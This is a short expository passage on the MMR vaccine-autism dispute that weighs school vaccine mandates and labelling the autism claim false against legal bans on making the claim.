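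In the dispute over whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, some protective measures are easier to justify than others. Measles spreads quickly and endangers infants, which favours requiring the vaccine at school. The scientific evidence is also strong enough for a website to label the autism claim false with some confidence. But a law against making the claim would need officials who could be trusted to stay right about vaccines for as long as the law was in force.
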